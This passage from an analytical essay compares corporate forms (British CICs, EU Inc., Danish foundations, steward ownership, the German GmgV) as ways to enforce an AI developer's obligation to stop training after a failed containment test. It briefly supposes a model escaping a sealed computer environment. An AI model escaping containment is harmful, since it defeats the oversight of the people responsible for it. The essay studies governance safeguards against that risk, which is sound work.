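Shareholders cannot vote to turn a CIC back into an ordinary company. It can only become a charity or a registered society (a cooperative or similar body), or dissolve, so it could not do what xAI did in Nevada. This permanence is the best thing the British form offers a stop obligation, but it protects the CIC's status and asset lock better than it protects any particular clause, which shareholders could still amend.

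### Could such a company pay for frontier AI?

Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

A CIC could lawfully sign the same contracts. Buying computing at the market price does not break the asset lock, and the company can take out ordinary loans at any interest rate, though interest that depends on the company's performance is capped. But it would have trouble finding shareholders. Lenders and data centre owners want a company to have plenty of shareholders' money to absorb losses before they do, and investors supply that money because they hope for very large gains.

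Suppose a CIC raised $90 billion from shareholders, around a tenth of Anthropic's commitments, and they wanted dividends of 10 per cent a year. To pay them $9 billion a year, it would need about $26 billion of annual distributable profit because of the dividend cap, while an ordinary company would need only $9 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

Most investors in AI developers expect to make money by selling their shares at a higher price. CIC shares can also rise in price, but buyers would know that private shareholders could never receive more than about a third of the profits. If this cut the company's value from $1 trillion to $350 billion, raising $100 billion would mean selling nearly 29 per cent of it instead of 10 per cent. This crude estimate probably exaggerates the discount for a company that would reinvest nearly all its profits for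 years anyway. Even so, the founders would have to give up more votes, and with them some of their ability to defend the stop obligation. Shares would also be less attractive as pay for researchers, who can get rich at rival companies.

A developer that expected enormous profits might tolerate the cap, since 35 per cent of those profits would still be a large sum. But a CIC also denies investors any share of the assets left when it is wound up, and its regulator can put an outsider in charge. Together, these restrictions make a CIC hard to sell to investors with $90 billion to spend, who can buy shares in a competitor instead.

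The spending commitments create a second problem, which no purpose-company law addresses. Anthropic's $895 billion would come to about $245 million a day if spread evenly over ten years. A developer that stopped training could use some of that computing to serve customers or resell it, but would still owe the rest. Its creditors could push for a restart even if its shareholders were willing to wait. A founder serious about stopping would want computing contracts that allow the company to suspend payments, and suppliers would charge for that right.

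A CIC suits smaller parts of the industry better. A laboratory that tests other companies' models, for example, needs far less capital and has good reason to show that nobody can buy it out.

### Is there room for a protected purpose in European law?

The CEM wants a common European model called LIFE (Legal Impact Framework for Enterprise). Mediatico describes it as a few shared principles, flexible enough for each country to fit into its own law. The CEM has 340 member organisations, but LIFE is still only its proposal.

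The comparative study *New Legal Frameworks for Purpose-driven Organisations* distinguishes two ways to harmonise such laws, through an international model that countries are free to copy or through binding European legislation. LIFE has features of both, since it would come from the European institutions but leave room for national variation. If it left sanctions to each country, an AI developer could register wherever sanctions were weakest.

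In March 2026, the European Commission published a proposal for EU Inc., an optional company form for start-ups. It is also known as the "28th regime" because it would sit alongside the 27 national systems. Founders could register online within 48 hours for no more than €100 (Oren, 2026, *EU Moves to Create a Single Corporate Framework to Boost European Startups*).

The Commission left out a protected purpose, although campaigners had asked for one. Pioneers Post's *Will you be able to mission-lock your company* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had earlier recommended an optional form for steward-owned companies, in which people bound to the purpose hold the votes and investors receive a limited share of the profits but no say. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response to the EC Public Consultation on 28th Regime* also discusses purpose and alternative forms of ownership.

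In June, René Repasi, the German Social Democrat in charge of the file in Parliament's legal affairs committee, reintroduced the idea. His amendments would create a voluntary variant, "EU Inc. SO", which, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU Inc*, would separate control from economic value. It resembles a German plan described in *Corporate Asset Locks* by Möslein and Sanders (2023), who helped to draft it. That plan would permanently reserve a company's profits for its purpose, which German founders have so far been able to do only with complicated two-tier structures.

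EU Inc. SO would have protected Faber from Danone's investors, because they would have had no votes. It would likewise protect an AI company's executive who stopped a training run, but it would not oblige anyone to stop. The stewards could decide that their mission was to build powerful AI before a less careful rival did, and investors could not overrule them. An obligation to stop would still require a precise clause and someone outside the company who could enforce it.

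The Commission opposed the variant when the committee discussed it in July. Its representative saw "clear merits" in steward ownership but said it did not fit the aims of attracting investment and giving investors a credible way to sell. CICs face the same difficulty. Campaigners answer that steward-owned companies reinvest more in research and are less likely to end up with foreign buyers. More than 350 entrepreneurs and investors in 17 countries have backed the campaign, but that doesn't show whether any of them could finance a frontier developer.

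Without the variant, a founder could try to protect a purpose through the company's articles, but Repasi's own draft might make this harder. The Commission's text would let the regulation or the articles govern corporate matters. An amendment to the recitals in Repasi's *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) adds that the articles may do so only "where expressly authorised by this Regulation". An unusual clause, such as a scientists' veto over training, might then be invalid unless the regulation expressly allowed it.

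It is also unclear whether an EU Inc. registered in France could become a mission company. The draft regulation applies national law to anything it does not cover, which suggests that the company could. But when Parliament called for the new form in January, by 492 votes to 144, it insisted that member states should not keep or add diverging rules (European Parliament's *The 28th Regime* (2026)), and a mission committee might count as one.

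The EU Inc plan is not settled. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). Four days later, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported that obstacles made adoption in 2026 difficult. The next day, Euronews explained that the plan had stalled in Parliament because parties and trade unions feared it would weaken workers' rights, which were the main dispute rather than purpose.

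## Does ownership by a foundation prevent a Danone?

Danone's investors could remove Emmanuel Faber because their shares carried votes. Two funds with about 4 per cent between them only had to persuade the other shareholders, or the directors who answered to them. A founder can prevent this by giving most of the votes to an owner that investors can neither buy nor replace.

In Denmark, a company's controlling owner is often a foundation. The country has about 1,300 commercial foundations, according to *Fonde får friere tøjler* (Eisenberg, 2026). *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025) lists Novo Nordisk, Mærsk, Danfoss and Grundfos among the large companies they own. In 2025 the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk replaced most of the company's board. Foundation control therefore protects directors from activist funds, but the foundation itself can still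 remove them.

### Keeping control with a minority of the shares

The founder must first give the shares away permanently. Under Denmark's act on commercial foundations (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, March 2025 text), a foundation's assets are irrevocably separate from its founder's and belong to nobody outside the foundation. The foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its board. The board needs at least three members, and the foundation's charter (*vedtægt*) states who appoints them. The founder and close relatives can form a majority only if the public regulator agrees. The minimum capital is 300,000 kroner, roughly €40,000, so a start-up could afford to set up a foundation.

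The company remains an ordinary company that can list on a stock exchange. It usually issues two classes of share, which Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the brewer Carlsberg, describes as a way to combine long-term control with market discipline and outside capital. For example, if each A share carries ten votes and each B share one, and the foundation holds only A shares while everyone else holds only B shares, a foundation with a fraction *a* of the capital has 10*a* / (1 + 9*a*) of the votes. With 20 per cent of the capital it has 71 per cent of the votes, and it keeps a majority until its stake falls to one eleventh, or about 9 per cent.

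Novo Nordisk uses this ten-to-one ratio. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of the capital and 77 per cent of the votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings. Its share of the votes is slightly lower than the formula gives because some of its shares are B shares. All other investors combined have only 23 per cent of the votes.

An AI developer controlled by a foundation could raise far more money than a British community interest company, because its B shares can pay full dividends and nothing caps their value. But its founders would have to permanently give the foundation a controlling stake. In a developer worth $1 trillion, the smallest such stake would be worth about $91 billion. Giving the shares away would be much easier in the first year, when they are worth little.

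Under Danish company law, electing directors takes a simple majority of votes, but changing a company's articles normally takes two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. A foundation in Novo's position can therefore choose the board alone, but it could not repeal a stop obligation in the articles if most other investors objected. Those investors could not repeal it without the foundation either. In a French listed company, investors with two thirds of the votes could repeal it by themselves.

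### What the foundation has to do, and who makes it

The articles would still bind only the company. To bind the controlling owner as well, a founder would put a second clause in the foundation's charter. That clause could require the foundation to use its votes to stop the company from further training a model that has failed a containment test.

The act requires the foundation's board to serve only the foundation's purpose and interests, and makes breaching that duty punishable by a fine. Board members may not be paid more than is usual for such work, and they may not speculate in the shares of companies the foundation controls. Danone's directors, by contrast, could own Danone shares and profit if the price rose. A foundation's board members therefore have less to gain personally from a profitable breach, but the foundation still loses dividends, and with them money for its grants, when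 the company stops selling something.

The regulator is the Danish Business Authority. It checks whether a foundation follows the law and its charter, and leaves business judgments to the board. It can:

- demand any information it needs for its work;
- appoint investigators, at the foundation's expense;
- require the board to hold a meeting;
- order the board to comply with the charter;
- impose daily or weekly fines on board members who fail to carry out their duties towards it;
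- remove a board member who has proved unsuitable, and fill the seat if nobody does so as the charter requires;
- decide that the foundation should sue its own board members.

French law gives no public body comparable powers over a mission company. A foundation's auditor must also tell the authority immediately about any non-trivial breach of the charter. French shareholders have no such source of information, and a French verifier may go two years between checks on a company.

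However, the auditor mostly examines accounts, which would not show that a model had escaped from a sealed computer environment. The founder would have to require the testing laboratory to send its results to the auditor as well. The Danish authority also has powers over the foundation but not directly over the company, so it would have to order the foundation's board to use its votes, and the board could appeal within four weeks. Britain's CIC regulator, by contrast, could put its own manager in charge of a developer.

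### Changing the charter

Shareholders have no vote on changes to a foundation's charter, and the board cannot change it alone. Under the 2025 text, the board had to propose the change and the Business Authority had to allow it. Any change of purpose also needed the consent of the Department of Civil Affairs. This procedure applied even if the charter gave someone else the right to amend it.

NJORD's *Erhvervsankenævnet underkender Civilstyrelsens praksis for vedtægtsændringer* explains that the Department of Civil Affairs used to allow a change to a foundation's purpose only when the purpose had become impossible or clearly inappropriate to fulfil. In May 2018 an appeals board rejected that practice and held that the purpose need only have become inappropriate, provided the change agrees with the founder's wishes.

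A 2026 reform also loosened the procedure. The government's bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), removed the requirement for the second agency's consent and wrote into the act the lower standard, under which a purpose could be changed if it had become inappropriate or difficult for the foundation to follow. Eisenberg reported on 6 September that Parliament had just passed the reform and it would take effect that month.

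"Inappropriate" is a low bar for changing a stop obligation. A new board could argue that rivals had kept training and that stopping would now only let them take the lead, much as Dario Amodei argues against a general halt. The Business Authority would have to decide whether this made the clause inappropriate or was the situation the founder wrote it for. A careful founder would put in writing from the start that the foundation should insist on a stop even if competitors carry on.

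The reform also shows that a foundation's permanence depends on Parliament. Founders who had relied on two agencies to guard their purpose could lose one of them even if their charters stayed the same. This protection is still much stronger than the French one. A regulator with no money at stake would examine the reasons for a change, while shareholders in a mission company can drop a clause because it is expensive.

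### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and by 2025 it was losing market share in the United States to Eli Lilly. In May it announced the departure of its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, citing market difficulties and the falling share price. Bluebell had made similar arguments against Faber at Danone.

The foundation then sought changes to the board, and on 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree on its members. According to the chairman, Helge Lund, the directors had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, and the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the directors called a shareholders' meeting rather than contest the changes. Seven of the eight shareholder-elected directors, including Lund and his deputy,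 decided not to stand. The eighth, Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, stayed, as did four employee representatives.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chairman of Novo Nordisk, where he had been chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Shareholders elected him on 14 November, along with a new vice chair, Cees de Jong, and new directors including Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The change took 24 days from the announcement.

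Some large investors did not support the foundation's candidates for Novo Nordisk's board. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and that CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, voted against them. The candidates were still elected, which Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board* called unsurprising, given the foundation's 77 per cent of the votes.

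So the share classes worked as intended, since outside investors could complain but not decide, but they didn't save the directors. If a foundation had held 77 per cent of Danone's votes, Bluebell would have had to persuade the foundation. Faber might have kept his job, but a foundation worried about Danone's margins and boardroom quarrels might also have dismissed him, perhaps sooner.

Much depends on the purposes set out in the foundation's charter. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes is to provide a stable basis for its companies' commercial and research activities, which gives it good reason to replace directors who are losing the American market. If an AI developer's foundation had a similar purpose, it might see a long halt in training as a threat to the business. It would protect a chief executive who stopped a training run only if its charter required it to put the stop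 ahead of the business's stability.

Legal control may also give a foundation less power than it appears to. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full authority over the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. No outside shareholder had a vote, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not about a stop obligation, but a foundation that halted a profitable training run could face the same threat from researchers whose shares were losing value.

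### Who watches the foundation?

Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company it is meant to oversee. Danish law allows a foundation's chairman to chair the board of a company the foundation controls, but not to work as an executive there without special permission. Sørensen did give up a third post, as chairman of Novo Holdings. His successor there, Lars Green, also sits on the foundation's board, according to Novo Holdings.

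Sørensen regards this as temporary. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that he intends to stay for two to three years and told investors this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" in the long run.

Some research supports his unease. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann and the Danish economist Steen Thomsen, found that Danish foundation-owned companies had better financial results where the foundation's leadership kept more distance from the company's management. They argue that distance makes a foundation's board judge the company roughly as an outside owner would, whereas people who run both are partly judging themselves. This is a correlation, and well-run foundations may simply be more likely to separate the two boards.

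An earlier paper by Thomsen and three colleagues, *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less than others, survived longer and replaced their managers less often. The last result suggests that Novo Nordisk's year was unusual, but an owner that rarely replaces managers will also tend to keep careless ones along with the careful.

For a stop obligation, the distance between the foundation and the developer would matter in a way these studies did not measure. Someone who chaired both would help approve a training run and then have to decide whether it broke the charter. The foundation has no shareholders of its own who could object. The Business Authority can intervene, and an independent committee publishes recommendations on good governance, but a foundation may depart from those recommendations if it explains why.

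### Steward ownership with a veto share

A founder who doesn't want to set up a foundation can separate votes from profits inside the company through steward ownership, which Repasi proposed for EU Inc. The stewards work for the company or are close to it. According to *Einführung einer neuen Rechtsform, einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2024), an entry by Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum, a German association that campaigns for the idea, they see themselves as managing the company in trust and don't treat it as personal wealth.

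The stewards could later agree to undo all this and sell the company. To prevent that, some companies give a veto share to an outside foundation. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave one to the Purpose Foundation in 2018. The share carries 1 per cent of the votes and the right to block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that keep votes and profits apart. Ecosia's two owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it. They kept control of everyday business, which the veto doesn't cover.

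A developer could add its stop clause to the matters covered by the veto, so that the stewards could not repeal the clause without the outside foundation's consent. That would protect the text better than a French shareholder vote does. But the stewards could still ignore the clause, because a veto works only when somebody has to ask for consent, and management could quietly continue a training run without asking. The simplified French company in the earlier example avoided this problem by requiring the scientists' consent for the training itself and by sending them the test result directly.

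The veto holder also needs the staff and money to use its veto. A foundation that holds veto shares in dozens of small companies can judge whether a proposed sale breaks the rules. It would need different staff to judge a proposal to replace one containment test with another, and money for lawyers if a developer with billions in revenue challenged its refusal.

### Germany's plan for locked assets

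The German plan that Möslein and Sanders helped draft would create a separate company form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with locked assets. It began as an academic draft in 2020. According to Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)*, members could neither take out profits nor freely sell or bequeath their membership.

The plan has moved slowly through politics. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a think tank that opposes it, recalls that the previous government listed it as number 37 of 41 growth measures in the summer of 2024 and later collapsed. That government's finance minister, Christian Lindner, had dismissed the idea as a superfluous topic of the Berlin bubble. The next coalition promised the new form in 2025, with an "unalterable" lock on assets and no tax privileges or disadvantages. The justice and finance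 ministries' *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (BMJV und BMF, 2026) sets out how it might work.

That was only a framework, and a motion in the Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, calls on the government to present a bill as soon as possible. The notaries' association welcomed the framework in Deutscher Notarverein's *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). But the lawyers' association objected in Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) that such companies would find it harder to raise money, that capital would end up in the wrong places, and that a permanent asset lock is dangerous.

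The first objection is serious for an AI developer, because a company that can never distribute its profits has little to offer the investors who pay for frontier models. The GmgV would be stricter than the British asset lock, which allows capped dividends. It might still suit a testing laboratory, or a developer of small specialised models that could fund itself from loans and its own earnings.

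The asset lock would remove one motive for breaking a stop obligation, because members could not take the extra profit. But the coalition agreement makes only the lock unalterable, not the company's purpose or an individual clause about training. A GmgV could therefore comply with the lock and still spend its profits on a model it had promised not to build.

### Ownership and oversight

Levillain and colleagues compare steward ownership with the French mission company and distinguish two ways a company can drift from its purpose. One is pressure for profit, and the remedy is to change who owns the company. The other is uncertainty about what the purpose requires, for instance when two of its aims conflict. Changing the owner doesn't resolve that uncertainty, because a steward with no interest in profit can be just as wrong about a hard question as an investor. Levillain and colleagues recommend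 oversight of the kind a mission committee provides.

They add that misuse and bad management have occurred even in organizations that people thought safe because of who owned them, such as cooperatives, mutuals and foundation-owned companies, citing Hansmann and Thomsen on foundation ownership. They conclude that the two approaches should be combined. Stewards would keep the mission from disappearing when shares change hands, and a mission committee would keep the stewards from using the company's resources irresponsibly.

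The inventors of the mission company unsurprisingly find that steward ownership lacks what the mission company provides, but their argument is convincing here because each model supplies something the other lacks. Danone had a committee that could ask for documents but no owner committed to the mission. Novo Nordisk has an owner that can change the board in 24 days and a regulator that checks whether that owner follows its charter, but Danish law does not require a committee of specialists to question the company's plans.

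A Danish foundation could presumably hold the controlling shares of a French mission company. The table compares that combination with the other forms in a case where a developer continues a forbidden training run.

| Form | Who would notice | Who could act within days | Who watches the controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company controlled by a Danish foundation | The foundation's board, if the company or the laboratory informs it | The foundation's board | The Danish Business Authority, with reports from the auditor |
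| Steward-owned company with a veto share | The stewards, if they work closely with the models | The stewards | The veto holder, on the matters its share covers |
| German GmgV, as planned | Managers and members | Members, if the articles give them the power | Depends on the final law |
| French mission company controlled by a Danish foundation | The mission committee, if it asks for the test results | The foundation's board | The Danish Business Authority, with reports from the auditor |

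How quickly the foundation could act would depend on whether the company was listed. Suppose again that the model fails its test on Monday 10 July 2028 and the managers continue the training run. If the foundation owns every share of an unlisted company, it can replace the board that week. If the company is listed and the foundation moves as fast as Novo's foundation did, new directors take over on 3 August, more than six weeks before the run ends. The foundation might not need to wait for the shareholder vote. Novo's directors gave way once they accepted that they would lose theirs, so a phone call from an owner with 77 per cent of the votes might be enough to stop the run.

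All of this depends on the foundation wanting to stop. If its board agrees with the managers that the test is flawed, the mission committee can criticise both in its annual report, and the laboratory or the auditor can alert the Business Authority, which could then order the foundation to follow its charter. But the authority's officials supervise some 1,300 foundations, mostly on money and procedure, and they would have to decide within weeks whether a disputed safety test was valid. They would not have to make that decision if the charter made the laboratory's result binding.

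The founder could also give the laboratory a direct role, such as the right to appoint two members of the foundation's board. Under the 2026 bill, if a charter gave an outsider a part in running the foundation, nobody could take it away without that outsider's consent, except in special circumstances.
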